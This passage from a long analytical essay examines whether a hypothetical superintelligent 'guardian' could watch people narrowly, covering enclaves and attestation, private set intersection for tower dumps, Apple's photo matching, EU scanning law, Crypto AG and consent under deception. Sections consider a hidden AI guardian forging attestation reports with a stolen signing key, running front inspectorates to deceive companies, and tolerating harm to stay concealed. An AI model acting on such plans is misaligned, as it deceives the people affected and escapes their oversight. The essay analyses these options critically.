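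Whoever sets up an enclave needs access to the company's premises. The company must either agree to this or be forced to allow it, and either way it knows that a check is taking place. An enclave therefore requires more cooperation than a zero-knowledge proof. The prover in a zero-knowledge proof can deny outsiders access to its computers, because it would gain nothing by tampering with them.

### An enclave on the guardian's machine

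A guardian could also restrict itself by putting phone records, say, into an enclave whose program answers only certain questions, such as whether anyone has contacted a known supplier of nerve-agent ingredients. This is close to Drexler's sealed system, with a chip as the boundary.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle requests too large for an iPhone. Apple runs the servers but limits what it can see of its customers' data. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* describes how Apple publishes the code of some important security components and gives researchers an environment in which to run and inspect the software. Apple also takes high-resolution images of hardware during manufacture and audits its data centres under third-party oversight. Much of the assurance therefore comes from outsiders to whom Apple has given access.

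The restriction works only if the records reach the guardian in a form it can't read. The telephone company would ask for an attestation report, confirm that the program answers only the permitted questions, and encrypt its records with the enclave's public key. If the guardian tapped the telephone lines instead, it would already have readable copies. The callers don't have to do anything, but the telephone company has to know that the enclave exists.

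A hidden guardian might still use an enclave to keep its records unreadable to a thief, or to those of its own components that shouldn't see them. This would limit what some parts of the system can learn, so it counts against the strong reading of the argument, that a hidden guardian can't limit itself. But the guardian owns the machine. If people can defeat these chips with $159 worth of parts, a superintelligence presumably can too, so the limit would last only as long as the guardian wanted. Outsiders would also receive no attestation report, so they would have no assurance that the limit existed.

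An open guardian has the same physical power over its machines. To make the restriction hold against the guardian itself, people would have to keep the machines somewhere it couldn't reach, perhaps with several rival groups each running a copy. The Ritual author points out that extra copies make wrong answers easier to catch but leaks more likely, because one honest group is enough to notice an error and one dishonest group is enough to leak the records. Suppose ten groups each hold a copy, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are corrupt, so that nobody reports a false answer, is about one in ten trillion. The chance that at least one is corrupt and can leak the records is about 40%. Splitting the records between the groups with secure multiparty computation would reduce the risk of a leak but slow the searches.

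Few citizens would check an attestation report themselves. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* includes a study of more than 800 non-experts, who became more comfortable with such systems as outside review increased. Adding a minute of explanation to the study's introductory video cut the rate of common misconceptions by at least half. The study suggests that ordinary people can get some reassurance from other people's checks if they hear about them, although their comfort isn't evidence that a system is secure.

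### If the guardian held the signing key

Every attestation ultimately depends on the manufacturer's signature. A guardian could secretly hold the private key that makes this signature, either by stealing it or by controlling the manufacturer. Intelligence agencies have secretly owned suppliers of security equipment before.

The guardian could then certify a chip that doesn't exist. It could read the telephone records on an ordinary computer and sign a report saying that the approved search program was running in an enclave. The telephone company would check the signatures, the random number and the measurement, and find them all correct. Reviewing the published code wouldn't help, because the guardian wouldn't be running it.

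The key alone wouldn't open an enclave on someone else's machine. To read what a DNA company sends to a genuine enclave in the cloud, the guardian would also have to intercept the connection and put its own false enclave at the other end. The Ritual author considers a human version of this attack, and thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their chips, although this is speculation. A government could in principle compel the chipmaker to hand over keys and the cloud provider to give access to the connection, and could forbid both to mention it. In 2023, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and usually come with such a gag order. The government would need help from both companies, but a guardian able to watch all communications would need only the key.

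A hidden guardian with the key could thus watch more broadly. People send an enclave data they would never give a stranger, because they believe nobody else can read it. The more they relied on enclaves for privacy, the more the guardian could collect. The key would not give the guardian any new way to limit itself, nor would it help the guardian check other people's reports, since that requires only the manufacturer's public key, which anyone can have.

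Breaking the signature scheme would have the same effect as stealing the key, so attestation depends both on the chip and on some of the assumptions that AI systems began to test in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX, which should help against a quantum computer but not against a leaked key.

People could make a stolen key harder to use. Manufacturers could list every chip certificate in a public log, as the issuers of website certificates already do, and witnesses could match the entries to real machines. This would expose a certificate for an imaginary chip, but not the use of a key that the guardian had extracted from a real one. The telephone company could also demand reports from the chips of two rival makers, so that a guardian would need both keys. But TEE.fail broke Intel's and AMD's protections with similar equipment, so two makers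 may not be much safer than one. A guardian whose existence and rules were public could hold the key just as secretly as a hidden one, and people could not detect this from the reports.

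## Searching records without involving the people in them

Police work is the hardest case for the claim that the watched party has to cooperate. A bank robber on the run won't prove anything about himself, but his phone company holds records about him. Cryptographers have designed ways to search such records that expose the robber and protect everyone else's privacy, without requiring him or them to do anything.

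### The High Country Bandits

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a series of rural banks. The surveillance videos didn't show their faces, but a witness had seen one of them use a mobile phone. Lux (2020), in *Privacy in the Dumps*, describes how the FBI obtained "tower dumps" for four of the robberies. A tower dump is a list of every phone that connected to a particular mast during a particular period. The lists contained about 150,000 numbers, and only two of these, both belonging to the robbers, appeared near all four banks. (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, give three banks and one phone.)

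The FBI only needed the numbers that appeared on every list, but to find them it collected the whereabouts of nearly 150,000 people who had nothing to do with the robberies. Segal and colleagues point out that nobody outside the FBI knows whether it kept those numbers, investigated any of them or passed the lists to other agencies.

*Private set intersection* lets parties find the entries their lists have in common while keeping the other entries hidden. It would let the FBI answer its question without obtaining the lists. SecureDNA's DNA search uses a closely related method. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) designed a version for tower dumps in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, whose title refers to the case.

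### Computing with shares

Private set intersection is one kind of secure multiparty computation, and addition is the easiest kind. Suppose three phone companies want to know how many of their customers in total called a certain number, without showing one another their own counts of 12, 30 and 5. Each company splits its count into three random shares that add up to the count once the hundreds are dropped, then keeps one share and gives one to each of the others.

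| | Share for company 1 | Share for company 2 | Share for company 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 splits 12 | 40 | 55 | 17 |
| Company 2 splits 30 | 71 | 8 | 51 |
| Company 3 splits 5 | 22 | 90 | 93 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 33 | 53 | 61 |

Each company announces the total of the shares it received. The three totals add up to 147, and dropping the hundred leaves 47, the right answer. Company 1 has seen only one share of each of the other counts, and one share is just a random number.

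Multiplying shared numbers takes extra rounds of messages, but additions and multiplications are enough to build any program. In the 1980s Andrew Yao, and then Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed that parties can compute any function this way. If everyone follows the protocol and fewer than half of the parties pool what they know, the secrecy can hold even against unlimited computing power. This assumes that nobody can tap the lines between the parties, since an eavesdropper who collected all the shares could add them up.

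### How the agencies find the matches

In the Bandits protocol, government agencies carry out the computation. Segal and colleagues tested it with three agencies, to match the three branches of government. Each agency has a private key and a public key for ElGamal encryption. A repository holds the tower dumps with every phone number encrypted under the public keys of all the agencies, so nobody can read a number unless every agency helps.

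ElGamal encryption is randomised, so encrypting the same number twice gives two results that look unrelated. This protects the repository but prevents anyone from comparing the lists. The agencies therefore convert the records to another kind of encryption, Pohlig–Hellman, which always turns the same number into the same result. The two kinds are compatible, so the agencies can add and remove layers of either in any order.

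1. The agencies agree on the lists to compare, and each creates a temporary Pohlig–Hellman key.
2. The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from every record, adds a Pohlig–Hellman layer and passes the records on. It can't read them, because the other agencies' layers are still in place.
3. The other agencies do the same in turn. Every record now has only Pohlig–Hellman layers.
4. The agencies compare the records and pick out those that appear on every list.
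5. Each agency removes its Pohlig–Hellman layer from the matches and from nothing else, which reveals the matching phone numbers. The agencies then delete their temporary keys.

An example with small numbers, again using remainders after division by 23, shows why this works. Suppose the robber's phone number is 6. Two agencies have the private keys 3 and 4, so their public keys are 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16, and the product of the public keys has remainder 13. To encrypt 6, someone picks a random *r* and stores the pair (2ʳ, 6 · 13ʳ). With *r* = 2 for the first bank and *r* = 5 for the second, the same phone number gives (4, 2) and (9, 1).

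The first agency divides the second number in each pair by the cube of the first, because its private key is 3. It then squares both numbers, because its temporary key is 2. The second agency divides the second number by the fourth power of the first and cubes the result, because its own temporary key is 3.

| | Record from the first bank | Record from the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| In the repository | (4, 2) | (9, 1) |
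| After the first agency | (16, 2) | (12, 8) |
| After the second agency | 12 | 12 |

The records now match, because both are 6 raised to the power 2 · 3. A different phone number, such as 9, would have come out as 3 on every list. To recover the robber's number, the second agency raises 12 to the power 4, which undoes its temporary key and gives 13. The first agency raises 13 to the power 6 and gets 6.

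The agencies learn slightly more than the matches, such as how long each list is and how many phones appear on two of the lists but not on the third.

The 2014 program took 116.2 minutes to compare 150,000 records. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes, mainly because it processed many records at once on better computers. Nobody whose phone is on the lists, including the robbers, contributes anything to the search.

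### One agency can stop the search

Before decrypting anything, the agencies can count the matches. If two of the banks had been in the same town, hundreds of residents might have been near both. When there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key, since the others can't finish without it. They would then have to agree on a narrower warrant and run the protocol again. An agency can also keep its own count of these searches and refuse to take part once they exceed an agreed limit.

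This veto protects bystanders only if at least one agency is willing to use it. If all the agencies colluded, they could decrypt the entire repository, which Segal and colleagues describe as equivalent to the current situation. Segal and colleagues also assume that every participant follows the steps. A rogue agent who didn't could alter the data to incriminate someone, although they suggest zero-knowledge proofs might prevent this.

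ElGamal encryption relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, so an agency with a superintelligence that could solve it would be able to read the repository without anyone's help. Random shares held by separate parties would withstand that attack, as long as the superintelligence couldn't obtain enough of them.

### From one suspect to 27,000 contacts

When the agencies have a suspect, they may search for his associates, which is known as contact chaining. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three calls deep exposes 30³ = 27,000 people. Anyone who recently called the same pizza restaurant as the suspect is only two calls away from him.

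Segal and colleagues' second protocol involves the phone companies directly. The warrant specifies a target, a maximum number of steps and a limit on how many contacts a phone may have before the search stops going through it. This limit keeps the search from spreading through a restaurant's phone to all its other callers.

1. The agencies send the target's encrypted number to the company that serves it. The company ignores any request that lacks a signature from every agency.
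2. The company decrypts the number and sends it back encrypted under all the agencies' keys. It also looks up the number's contacts and encrypts each of them so that only that contact's own phone company can read it.
3. The agencies forward each contact to the right company, which repeats the process until the search reaches its maximum depth.

The agencies end up with a list of encrypted phone numbers that none of them can read alone. They can then compare it with other encrypted lists, such as a tower dump, and decrypt only the numbers that appear on every list.

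In tests, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took just under two minutes, and one that returned 149,535 took about ten. The tests used 1.6 million users of a Slovak social network, divided among four simulated phone companies, so a national phone network would be a much larger job. But the time grew in proportion to the number of results, and Segal and colleagues expect the overhead of protecting privacy to stay reasonable.

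The phone companies learn who the target is and which of their own customers the search includes. Segal and colleagues regard this as a further check on the agencies, but they also mention a way to keep this information from the companies. The companies would encrypt all their records in advance, and the agencies would fetch the ones they wanted by *oblivious transfer*, a technique that lets someone retrieve items from a list without its owner learning which ones. A company would then know that a search was under way but not whose records it concerned.

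### Does the search have to be public?

Segal and colleagues designed their protocols around their Openness Principle, which requires any surveillance process that uses private information about untargeted people to be public and unclassified. A secret process may use only public information, or private information that agencies obtained about targets with a warrant and through an open process. The details of a particular investigation can stay secret, but citizens must be able to read the procedure and challenge it politically.

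The openness comes from the designers' view of how a democracy should behave, and the mathematics doesn't require it. If a government classified the whole procedure and swore the agencies and phone companies to secrecy, the computation would still find the same matches and hide the same bystanders.

There is still a practical reason to make the process public. The bystanders' privacy depends on independent agencies and tight limits, and outsiders can't judge either if the process is secret. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford report the objection that a compliant court could set a limit high enough to decrypt every record in a tower dump. They reply that surveillance works this way now but doesn't have to. Publishing the rules would at least let people see if the limit was too high, but it wouldn't prove that the agencies weren't colluding.

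Feigenbaum and Ford propose a social contract in which researchers supply privacy-preserving tools and governments agree to use them openly, with published code. Some of their colleagues object to helping surveillance agencies at all. Others fear that officials would treat a solution to one narrow problem as proof that all mass surveillance is harmless. Another worry is that agencies would resist a future phone network that stored fewer records, because they had come to depend on searching those records. Feigenbaum and Ford call these concerns reasonable, but they think governments will keep collecting the data anyway, and governments now collect it in readable form.

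People whose records are searched can object in court, though usually afterwards. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to get location data from Google in three stages. Google first supplied anonymised data for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during one hour. The officers narrowed the list twice, and Google then named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court ruled that even though Google held Chatrie's location data, obtaining it was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The ruling doesn't ban police access to such data, as Macdonald (2026) notes in *Supreme Court limits police searches of phone location data*.

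The three stages were a manual attempt at a narrow search, but the officers still saw the movements of people they never named, and a trail that ends at someone's house can identify that person. Chatrie took no part in the search and could challenge it only because prosecutors charged him. Tower dumps are still in dispute. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Blanket Search of Cell Tower Data Unconstitutional* reports that a judge in Nevada ruled them unconstitutional but let the police use the evidence in that case.

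### Warrants built into a messaging app

Phone companies can search call records because they hold them in readable form. They can't do the same with *end-to-end encrypted* messages, which only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt. To search those messages, a watcher needs something to happen on the phones.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) examines whether police could get access to encrypted messages without a master key that someone might steal or misuse. In its design, a judge signs a warrant. The police then post an encrypted version of the warrant in a public log, along with a proof that the judge signed it and that it respects published limits, such as a maximum number of targets.

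1. The sender's app fetches the latest posting from the log.
2. It encrypts the message for the recipient in the usual way.
3. It makes a second encrypted copy for the police by combining the message with the encrypted warrants. This is a secure multiparty computation in which each side sends only one message.
4. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both copies contain the same text. The recipient's app rejects any message without a valid proof.
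5. The police process their copy. If an active warrant covers the message, they get the text, and otherwise they get nothing.

The sender's app has to do this for every message as part of the check, but the sender never learns whether a warrant covers her.

The design works only for messages sent after the police have posted the warrant. Investigators often want messages from before anyone suspected the sender, and reading those would require *extractable witness encryption*. This locks a message with a statement instead of a key, and anyone who has evidence that the statement is true can open it. Here the statement would be that a judge has signed a warrant covering the message and that the police have published the required notice.

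Green and colleagues prove that any system giving accountable access to past messages would amount to a form of this encryption. Cryptographers think a general-purpose version is unlikely to exist. A special version might be possible if a single organisation ran the log, but whoever controlled that organisation could bypass the safeguards. Green and colleagues conclude that meaningful security for past messages is impractical with known techniques. A master key would easily open old messages, but it would open everyone's, and someone could use it without leaving a trace.

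The work is meant as evidence for policymakers, not as a system to deploy. A determined criminal could encrypt his text before typing it into the app, and the police would then decrypt their copy and find only more encrypted text.

### Apple's photo matching

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos customers uploaded to its iCloud storage. The iPhone would do the matching, using a version of private set intersection.

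Apple would convert each known image into a "NeuralHash", a code designed to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture, then scramble the codes with a secret key and put the resulting table on every iPhone. For each photo on its way to iCloud, the phone would calculate the code and use the entry at the corresponding place in the table to encrypt a small voucher. The phone couldn't determine whether the photo matched a known image, and Apple's servers could open the voucher's outer layer only if it did.

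Each voucher contained a share of another key, and Apple needed about thirty shares from one account to reconstruct it. (Two points determine a straight line, and a more complicated curve can require thirty.) Apple couldn't view any of the matching pictures until it had enough shares. A member of staff would then look at low-resolution copies before reporting the customer.

Critics objected that a government could make Apple add other pictures to the list, and customers couldn't have checked for this, because the table was unreadable. Within weeks, researchers also produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same NeuralHash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

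| | Warrant-based access | Apple's photo matching |
|---|---|---|
| What opens the content | A warrant that covers the message | About thirty matches with a list |
| What the user can find out | Whatever the rules say the police must publish | That matching takes place, but not what is on the list |
| Who could widen the search | Police and a judge, within published limits | Apple and the organisations that supply the list |
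| Past content | Out of reach | Only what the phone uploads after matching starts |
| How to avoid it | Encrypt the text first or use another app | Turn off iCloud Photos |

Both designs require the watched party's phone to take part, but the owner doesn't control most of what the phone's software does. After Apple's announcement, a developer found an early version of the NeuralHash code in a system update that iPhones had been running for about eight months. There was no sign that Apple had used it to scan anyone's photos. Still, a company could install and run a matching program on its customers' phones without their knowledge or consent. The company's engineers would have to know, and outside researchers might eventually notice.

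### The law on scanning in December 2026

The European Union has argued since 2022 over "Chat Control", critics' name for a proposed law against child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's original proposal covered encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved a version that drops the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

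An interim regulation allows companies to scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) explains. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages under this regulation.

The permanent law is unsettled. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the main dispute as whether services may choose to scan everyone or must scan suspects. The European Parliament wants searches to target particular people, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and attempts to groom children.

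Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which chairs the Council, proposes removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit companies to scan messages on the phone before encrypting them, according to Reuter (2026), *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December, and if they fail to agree, the interim regulation stays in force.

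### Somebody else has to hold something

The Bandits protocol required nothing of the robbers, so it refutes the premise that narrow checks work only if the watched party cooperates. It is consistent with the weaker premise that someone other than the watcher must hold the data or a key and must take part.

In contact chaining, the phone companies hold the data and answer the agencies' queries. In the tower-dump search, the companies could hand over encrypted records and take no further part, because the protection comes from the agencies' separate keys. Feigenbaum and Ford allow an approved custodian that never dealt with the customers to hold the encrypted data. The arrangement can vary, but a party with both the records and all the keys can read any record, and the protocol restrains that party only as long as it chooses to comply.

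Far fewer people therefore need to know about a check than the argument implies. A guardian could run a narrow search of a country's phone records with the help of a few companies and two or three independent keyholders, without millions of customers knowing. The companies and keyholders would have to know that a search was happening, though with oblivious transfer the companies need not learn whom it was about. They would also need to be free to refuse, since a keyholder that always obeys the guardian adds no protection.

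## What a hidden guardian could still do

A narrow search of phone records needs companies and keyholders who know about the search, and a hidden guardian has neither. The guardian might still limit what it learns by restraining itself, reading evidence that people publish for one another, asking questions under a false name, or joining a computation that conceals who took part.

### Looking at everything and keeping almost nothing

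The simplest option is to check data and then delete whatever doesn't match, as the Bavarian police did with number plates. Their roadside devices covertly recorded every passing plate, with the place, time and direction of travel, and compared it with a list of wanted plates. If the plate wasn't on the list, the system deleted the record within seconds, before anyone had seen it. If the system found a match, an officer checked the picture and deleted it if the machine had misread the plate.

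A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria sued to keep his number plate out of the police's plate-scanning system. Germany's Federal Administrative Court rejected his case, holding that a check that finds nothing and leaves no trace doesn't interfere with anyone's rights. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, disagreed in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), reversing its own 2008 position. It reasoned that the police recorded each plate deliberately, to check whether that car was on their list. The driver was therefore a subject of the search whatever its result, and he could continue his journey only because his plate wasn't on the list.

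The judges did think that deletion made the intrusion much less serious, but they thought the secrecy of the checks and the fact that they could affect anybody made it more serious. It didn't help the police that drivers never noticed the devices and so weren't inconvenienced, because the drivers had still gone through a police check.

On this reasoning, a guardian that deletes what it collects is better than one that keeps it, but it still needs a justification for looking. The court also described a less intrusive device, a speed camera that measures every car but photographs only those that break the limit, so it collects no personal data about anyone else. A hidden guardian could use similar sensors, such as a port detector that responds only to radiation from bomb material and, like the sniffer dog, records nothing else about the cargo. For threats of this kind, a hidden guardian can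 limit even what it collects without anyone's help.

Most threats a guardian would worry about can't be detected this way. A plan to release a virus looks like any other correspondence until somebody reads it, and the training of a rival AI looks much like the training of a harmless one. The guardian has to read a great deal to detect them and then forget what it read, as the AI in Drexler's sealed system would.

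The privacy this leaves depends first on the list. If the list contained every plate in Bavaria, every Bavarian plate would match and none would be deleted. The court therefore required the police to limit the list to the purpose of each check, to have specific grounds for the check and to document those grounds. A hidden guardian would write its own list, and nobody could object to an entry.

The effect of deletion also depends on whether the guardian can look again. Police who delete a record of a passing car can't find out next week where the car was. But a guardian able to break into a phone company's computers could delete its own copy of the records tonight and read the originals tomorrow. Deletion would then be a decision not to look, which the guardian could reverse at any time. Deletion has more effect on things nobody else records, such as a conversation in a kitchen, because the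 guardian can't get those back.

The driver could sue only because the Bavarian police law was public and he could learn from it that he might be checked. If the guardian were hidden, nobody would be in a position to bring such a case. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector* also quotes the constitutional court as saying that the state may not record the whole of its citizens' exercise of their freedoms. A guardian that watched everyone but stored little might claim to respect this limit, although the number-plate decision suggests that even a few seconds of storage can count.

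### Reading what people publish for others

A hidden guardian can also check a published proof. Suppose the DNA company publishes a proof every evening, at its insurers' request, that it has screened the day's committed order book against a government list. The guardian downloads the proof and learns what the insurers learn. It never receives the orders, so it has nothing to forget. It also hasn't deceived the company, which published the proof for anyone to check.

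This would become more useful if public proofs became common. AI companies might one day publish proofs about their training runs to reassure one another, and a guardian could read them all. It could also use published attestation reports.

However, the guardian can't choose what the company proves. The company proves that its orders contain nothing on the government's list, but the guardian may know of a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The guardian can't ask the company to run the program again with one more entry, or to explain an odd result. It has to accept the publisher's program, dates and choice of what to commit.

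People also publish proofs only when they have a reason to, and somebody with a dangerous secret has good reason to avoid it. A laboratory that was secretly training a rival AI could publish impeccable proofs about its other models. A guardian could infer little from a missing proof, because most honest firms have never been asked for one. Few DNA providers, for instance, have screening that outsiders can identify. A guardian that relied on published evidence would need another way to check whatever the proofs left out.

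Collecting public evidence can be intrusive. Anyone can see a number plate, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that people keep an interest in not having such information recorded automatically and linked to other data. A guardian that collected every published proof and attestation report could work out which machines a company uses and when its business picks up. The company may not have expected anyone to collect all the proofs when it agreed to make each one public.

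### Crypto AG

If nobody has published the right proof, the guardian could ask for it through a regulator, an auditor or a supplier that people trust. Intelligence agencies have used such a front on a large scale. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based on internal CIA and German histories, describes how the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, each agency held half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned the company alone from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

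Miller put the number of Crypto AG's customer countries at more than 120, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts it at over sixty. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The company made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for the others, whose messages American and German codebreakers could then read. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency decoded came from Crypto AG's machines.

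According to the longer text of Miller's article, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the agencies paid about $5.75 million for the company and hid the purchase behind shell companies in Liechtenstein. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role. The agencies wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests wouldn't detect and that the company could blame on human error if anyone found them.

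The staff were harder to deceive than the customers. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the National Security Agency complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic. Frutiger had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the agency. The company had built it into fifty machines before executives noticed, and they sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

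Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He did not know the machines were rigged. His case led to years of bad publicity, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost at once.

### What a front can and cannot get

Crypto AG shows that a watcher can obtain cooperation without revealing itself. Its customers paid for the machines, installed them and typed their secrets into them for decades. But the agencies behind the company used this cooperation to read everything they could, so the case doesn't show that a front can be used for narrow checks.

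The front's role matters here. Crypto AG was a supplier, and a supplier can rig its equipment. A front could instead act as the verifier. Suppose the guardian secretly controls an inspectorate, which asks the DNA company for a zero-knowledge proof that its orders are clean. The proof keeps the details of the orders private from any verifier, including one that lies about who it is. From that exchange, the guardian learns only that the orders are clean. A hidden guardian can therefore use the method that the argument says it can't, and the company keeps as much privacy as it would with an open guardian.

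This holds only if the company gets its proving software from someone other than the inspectorate. If the inspectorate supplied it, the guardian could make the software leak the orders, and the inspectorate would be in the same position as Crypto AG. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the summary of a parliamentary inquiry, says that Crypto AG apparently never sold weak machines to Swiss authorities. One important reason was that the authorities could inspect the machines and influence their design. A different Swiss manufacturer did sell them insecure equipment, and the authorities closed the gap once they found it.

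A front also works badly on the most suspicious targets. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its links to the West, though according to the CIA's history, American spies still learned a good deal by monitoring other countries' dealings with Moscow and Beijing. A laboratory hiding a dangerous project would presumably be just as wary of a new inspectorate, and would keep it out unless the law required otherwise.

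Acting on what a front reveals can also expose the front. After the bombing of a Berlin disco in 1986, President Reagan described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin in such detail that other governments could tell someone had decoded them. Iran, which knew that Libya used the same machines, became more suspicious of its own. A watcher may also let harm happen to protect its source. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020) notes that the states behind Operation Condor, a campaign of repression and assassination by South American military regimes, used the machines too. It isn't clear how much American officials knew about the killings as a result. Tegmark's protector god, which allows some preventable suffering in order to stay hidden, would constantly face this choice.

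If people discover a front, they may stop trusting the honest institutions it resembled. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccination. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compares children of different ages in different districts and estimates that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%. If companies learned that an inspectorate was a front for a guardian, they might stop cooperating with any inspector.

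A superintelligence might avoid some of the CIA's mistakes. It wouldn't need to recruit human codebreakers, and it could perhaps run a firm in which no engineer grew suspicious. But the inspectorate would still need a legal mandate, premises and a history that stood up to questions, and each would give someone a chance to notice something wrong.

### Whether deceived cooperation is consent

The company in this example knows that somebody is checking it, and it takes part. Whether it consents is less clear, because it is mistaken about who is asking.

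Philosophers have discussed this kind of mistake mostly in connection with sex, although several of their arguments are general. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that deception removes consent whenever it concerns a "deal breaker", meaning a feature that would have made the person refuse, all things considered. In one of his examples, you let a friend dye your hair chestnut brown, but he has hidden from you that the dye is pink. You agreed to brown hair, so he had no permission to dye it pink. Dougherty's explanation is that people waive their rights for particular people and particular acts. A customer who lets a hairdresser touch her hair hasn't given him permission to touch anything else.

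If Dougherty is right, the question is whether the company would have refused a guardian that asked in its own name. If it would have agreed anyway, the deception made no difference to its consent. But the most obvious reason for a guardian to hide is that it expects people to object to it. Insofar as it is right about that, its identity is a deal breaker, and the cooperation that its fronts obtain isn't consensual. (A guardian might have other reasons to hide, such as a wish to let people feel that they run their own affairs.)

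*Consent and Deception* (Jubb 2017) replies that this standard is too strict. A landlord might insist that his tenants sing in the shower every morning. A tenant who falsely promises to sing doesn't seem to wrong him, even though he would otherwise have refused to let the flat. Jubb thinks that the seriousness of a lie depends on the interests people normally have in that type of agreement. *Not What I Agreed To* similarly reports that Dougherty's opponents typically say deception invalidates consent only when it concerns certain important matters.

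A guardian gains little from the more lenient view. Jubb contrasts the singing tenant with somebody who lets a flat he doesn't own, and he treats that lie as serious. A false inspectorate resembles the false landlord because it lies about its right to make the request. The guardian would do better to steer a real inspectorate with legal authority. The company would then be mistaken only about where its answer goes, although many companies would consider that important too.

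The same question arose in practice when British undercover police officers had relationships with women they were spying on. According to the campaign group Police Spies Out of Lives, one former officer told a public inquiry in 2021 that the woman he deceived wouldn't have slept with someone she knew to be an undercover officer. He was admitting that his job was a deal breaker, in almost Dougherty's sense. Prosecutors and courts have been slower to treat such deception as removing consent, and in December 2018 the courts rejected another woman's challenge to the prosecutors' decision in her case.

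A guardian could also defend its fronts without claiming that anyone consented. *Liability to Deception and Manipulation*, an article on undercover policing, argues that people's own actions can make them liable to be deceived, so that deceiving them doesn't wrong them. This might excuse deceiving someone who is making a biological weapon, but it doesn't obviously cover an inspectorate that questions hundreds of innocent companies to find that person.

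### Computing with someone who may not be there

Sometimes the request alone gives away the secret. Cryptographers often illustrate secure computation with two people who want to know whether they are attracted to each other. The computation outputs "yes" only if both are, so a person whose interest isn't returned never has to admit it. But whoever proposes the computation has already shown some interest.

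von Ahn, Hopper and Langford, in *Covert Two-Party Computation* (2005), found a way around this. Alice has a secret input *x*ᴀ and Bob has a secret input *x*ʙ, and *f* is the function they may want to compute. *Y* is the set of results that would interest them both. They hide their messages inside ordinary conversation, and the protocol guarantees three things, besides the usual secrecy of the inputs:

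- An eavesdropper can't tell whether Alice and Bob are computing something or just talking as they normally do.
- If *f*(*x*ᴀ, *x*ʙ) is in *Y*, the protocol reveals the result.
- If *f*(*x*ᴀ, *x*ʙ) isn't in *Y*, neither of them can tell whether the other took part at all.

For the couple, *f* is 1 if both are interested and 0 otherwise, and *Y* contains only 1. If Alice runs the protocol and gets no match, Bob may have taken part and said no, or he may have been chatting about the weather. Disguising the messages of an ordinary secure computation would fool an eavesdropper but wouldn't provide the third guarantee, because Alice and Bob would each know that the other was computing.

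A second example is closer to a guardian's position. An American agent and an Israeli agent have infiltrated the same terrorist cell, and neither knows about the other. They can covertly check each other's signed credentials, and if one of them tries this with a real terrorist by mistake, the terrorist notices nothing.

An engineer who suspected her laboratory was building something dangerous could use the same method to contact a guardian, if one existed. A company that suspected a guardian existed could use the method to offer a narrow check, hoping that a clean result would give the guardian less reason to read its files.

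Von Ahn and colleagues argue that nobody has to suggest the computation, because the instructions can be public. The instructions could, for instance, set the start at the first message after five in the afternoon, and anyone who wants to take part begins then. A guardian could post such instructions anonymously, or adopt ones that people had written themselves, without revealing that it existed. But covert computation requires the company to know the instructions, the function and its own role, and to choose to take part.

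### Who finds out, and what silence means

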